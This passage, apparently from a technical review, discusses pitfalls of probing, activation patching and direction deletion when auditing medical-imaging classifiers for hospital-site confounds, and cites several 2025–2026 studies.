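An auditor who used only the high-grade donor from A would conclude that the vector represents grade and that the classifier uses it. With all four donors, the auditor would see the large site effect but could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the hospital. Only the last column shows what the classifier does. A vector with a smaller site component would not necessarily be safer, because the least-squares probe from the same example, with weights of (1, 0.57), would raise the score by 2.57 for the low-grade donor from A.

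This risk is high for the linear classifiers that researchers often train on embeddings. A linear classifier with one output responds to a single direction. In an embedding of 1,280 numbers, the 1,279 directions perpendicular to it are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the output. A concept vector will almost always have a component along some of these directions, and any that encode the site can cause the same error.

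The comparison with the whole embedding is most informative when the donor differs from the recipient only in site. With the low-grade donor from A, the difference between 2.13 and 0 is obvious, whereas with the high-grade donor from A, 2.43 is close enough to 2 that the error could go unnoticed.

### Decodable but unused, used but hardly decodable

Probing and patching can lead to opposite conclusions about the same activation. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both to a vision transformer they had trained to count up to ten black shapes on a blank background, which it did perfectly. For patching, they compared images with and without some of the shapes. For probing, they trained linear classifiers to predict the count from single tokens.

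In the middle layers, probes on a single shape's token predicted the total count poorly. But when Huang and Chang copied such a token from an image with two shapes into an image with one, the model's answer changed from one to two. The one-shape image already had the same shape in that place, so the token must have carried some information about the rest of the donor image.

In the final layers, copying the shapes' tokens no longer changed the answer, even though probes on them were over 90% accurate. Probes on the summary token could predict the count with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the summary token is still receiving information from the other tokens in the middle layers, which would overwrite anything patched into it.

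The evidence that a token can be used without being decodable is somewhat weaker than the evidence that it can be decodable without being used. The probing task was to identify one of ten counts, while the main patching task was only to move the answer between one and two. A token could contain a rough signal of "more than one" that was enough for patching but not for an accurate probe. With three or four shapes, patches often moved the answer in the right direction without reaching the correct total, which fits this explanation.

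Huang and Chang confirmed the patterns on 20 pairs of images in a single model. If the patterns hold in pathology, a site signature that is easy to decode from a layer may not influence the diagnosis there, and a weak probe score wouldn't prove that a layer is free of the signature. The method is also harder to apply to tissue, because the tokens of two tissue images don't correspond unless both images show the same section. Huang and Chang knew which token to copy because they had placed each small shape exactly within one square of the model's grid.

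### Deleting a concept's direction

In another common test, researchers delete a probe's direction from the activations and measure how much worse the model performs. They interpret a large drop as a sign that the model needs the concept and no drop as a sign that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, June 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the concept usually remains in the activations after the deletion.

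Suppose a network stores a label *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses only the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the label from the second number. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first number, even though the label is still available, and doesn't change if it uses the second, even though the network depends on the label.

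Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang deleted the direction one probe used, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original's accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. To remove the label more thoroughly, Jiang kept training new probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe beat chance or a limit was reached. Jiang then ran the model without any of these directions and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions.

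This often reversed the conclusion. Deleting one direction had barely reduced networks' accuracy on the odd-or-even task. In two larger pretrained models, deleting the full set removed 71% of Pythia's above-chance accuracy and 89% of Mamba's, compared with under 3% for random directions. The results varied widely between training runs, and in most of the pretrained models' runs a probe could still detect the label after Jiang had deleted 256 directions, the maximum allowed. One small network still solved the task once the label was no longer linearly decodable, so the thorough test can also show that a concept is unnecessary.

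Training a new probe after the deletion takes little time and would be just as useful in pathology. For a label with two values, the LEACE method described earlier removes all linear information about the label in one step. But neither method corrects a concept vector that also contains information about the site. In the two-coordinate example, a classifier that uses only the hospital is 90% accurate on the original mix of slides, and deleting the (1, 2.4) direction would lower its accuracy to 53%. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on information about grade.

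A fairer test would estimate the directions for the label within each hospital, where the site can't predict the label, and delete those. The auditor could then separately delete the directions that encode the hospital, and compare the damage from each deletion with the damage from deleting random directions.

### Patching studies on medical images

A search in December 2026 found no study that copied activations between slides inside a pathology foundation model. PICASSO suppresses concepts by setting features to zero, which involves no donor image. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) instead generated artificial images that strongly activate a chosen tissue class in UNI. Pathologists agreed less about the classes of these images than about those of real ones (agreement scores of 0.31 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect).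 The researchers present the images as representations of concepts, not as explanations of how the model reaches a decision.

The results on interactions, learned directions and deletion come from language models and other sequence models, and the counting result comes from artificial images. The algebra behind the illusion applies to any network with disconnected and dormant directions, including a linear classifier on pathology embeddings. It is still unknown how often these errors occur in pathology or how large they are.

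At least one radiology study, *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), uses activation patching. It examines models that answer questions about medical images and can be misled by accompanying text. For example, a model may correctly detect pneumonia on a chest X-ray but change its answer when the text mentions that the patient has no cough. The researchers ran the same image with and without the misleading text, then copied each layer's activations from the clean run into the misled one. In one model, copying layers 12 to 17 did the most to restore the original answer. Suppressing a small set of attention heads reduced how often models followed the misleading text by up to 41 percentage points.

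The donor and recipient share one image in this design, so differences between hospitals can't explain the result. The design works because the researchers wanted to study the text. It can't isolate the effect of tumour in the same way, because nobody can add tumour to a piece of tissue or remove it while leaving everything else unchanged.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied the text that hospitals stamp in the corner of X-rays, which is closer to a site signature. They found an attention head that focused on the top left corner instead of the lungs in 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays. When they painted over the corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those 123 images and barely changed in the others. They edited the images and did not copy activations from a donor, although they label the method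 "activation patching" in a diagram.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off the head in a classifier trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads changed the diagnosis in 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that the network stores the text in many places, so removing a few heads has no specific effect.

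The classifier may use the text, but the results fit equally well with one that doesn't. The head already focused on the corner in a model trained only on everyday photographs, so it may simply respond to high contrast. Painting over the text changed the head's attention, which shows what the head responds to, but not whether the diagnosis depends on it.

The edited X-rays could settle the question, because each one shares its patient, hospital and lungs with the original. The classifier uses the text if removing it changes the diagnosis and painting over a blank corner of the same size does not. Copying the head's activation from the edited image into the run on the original image would then show how much of that change passes through the head.
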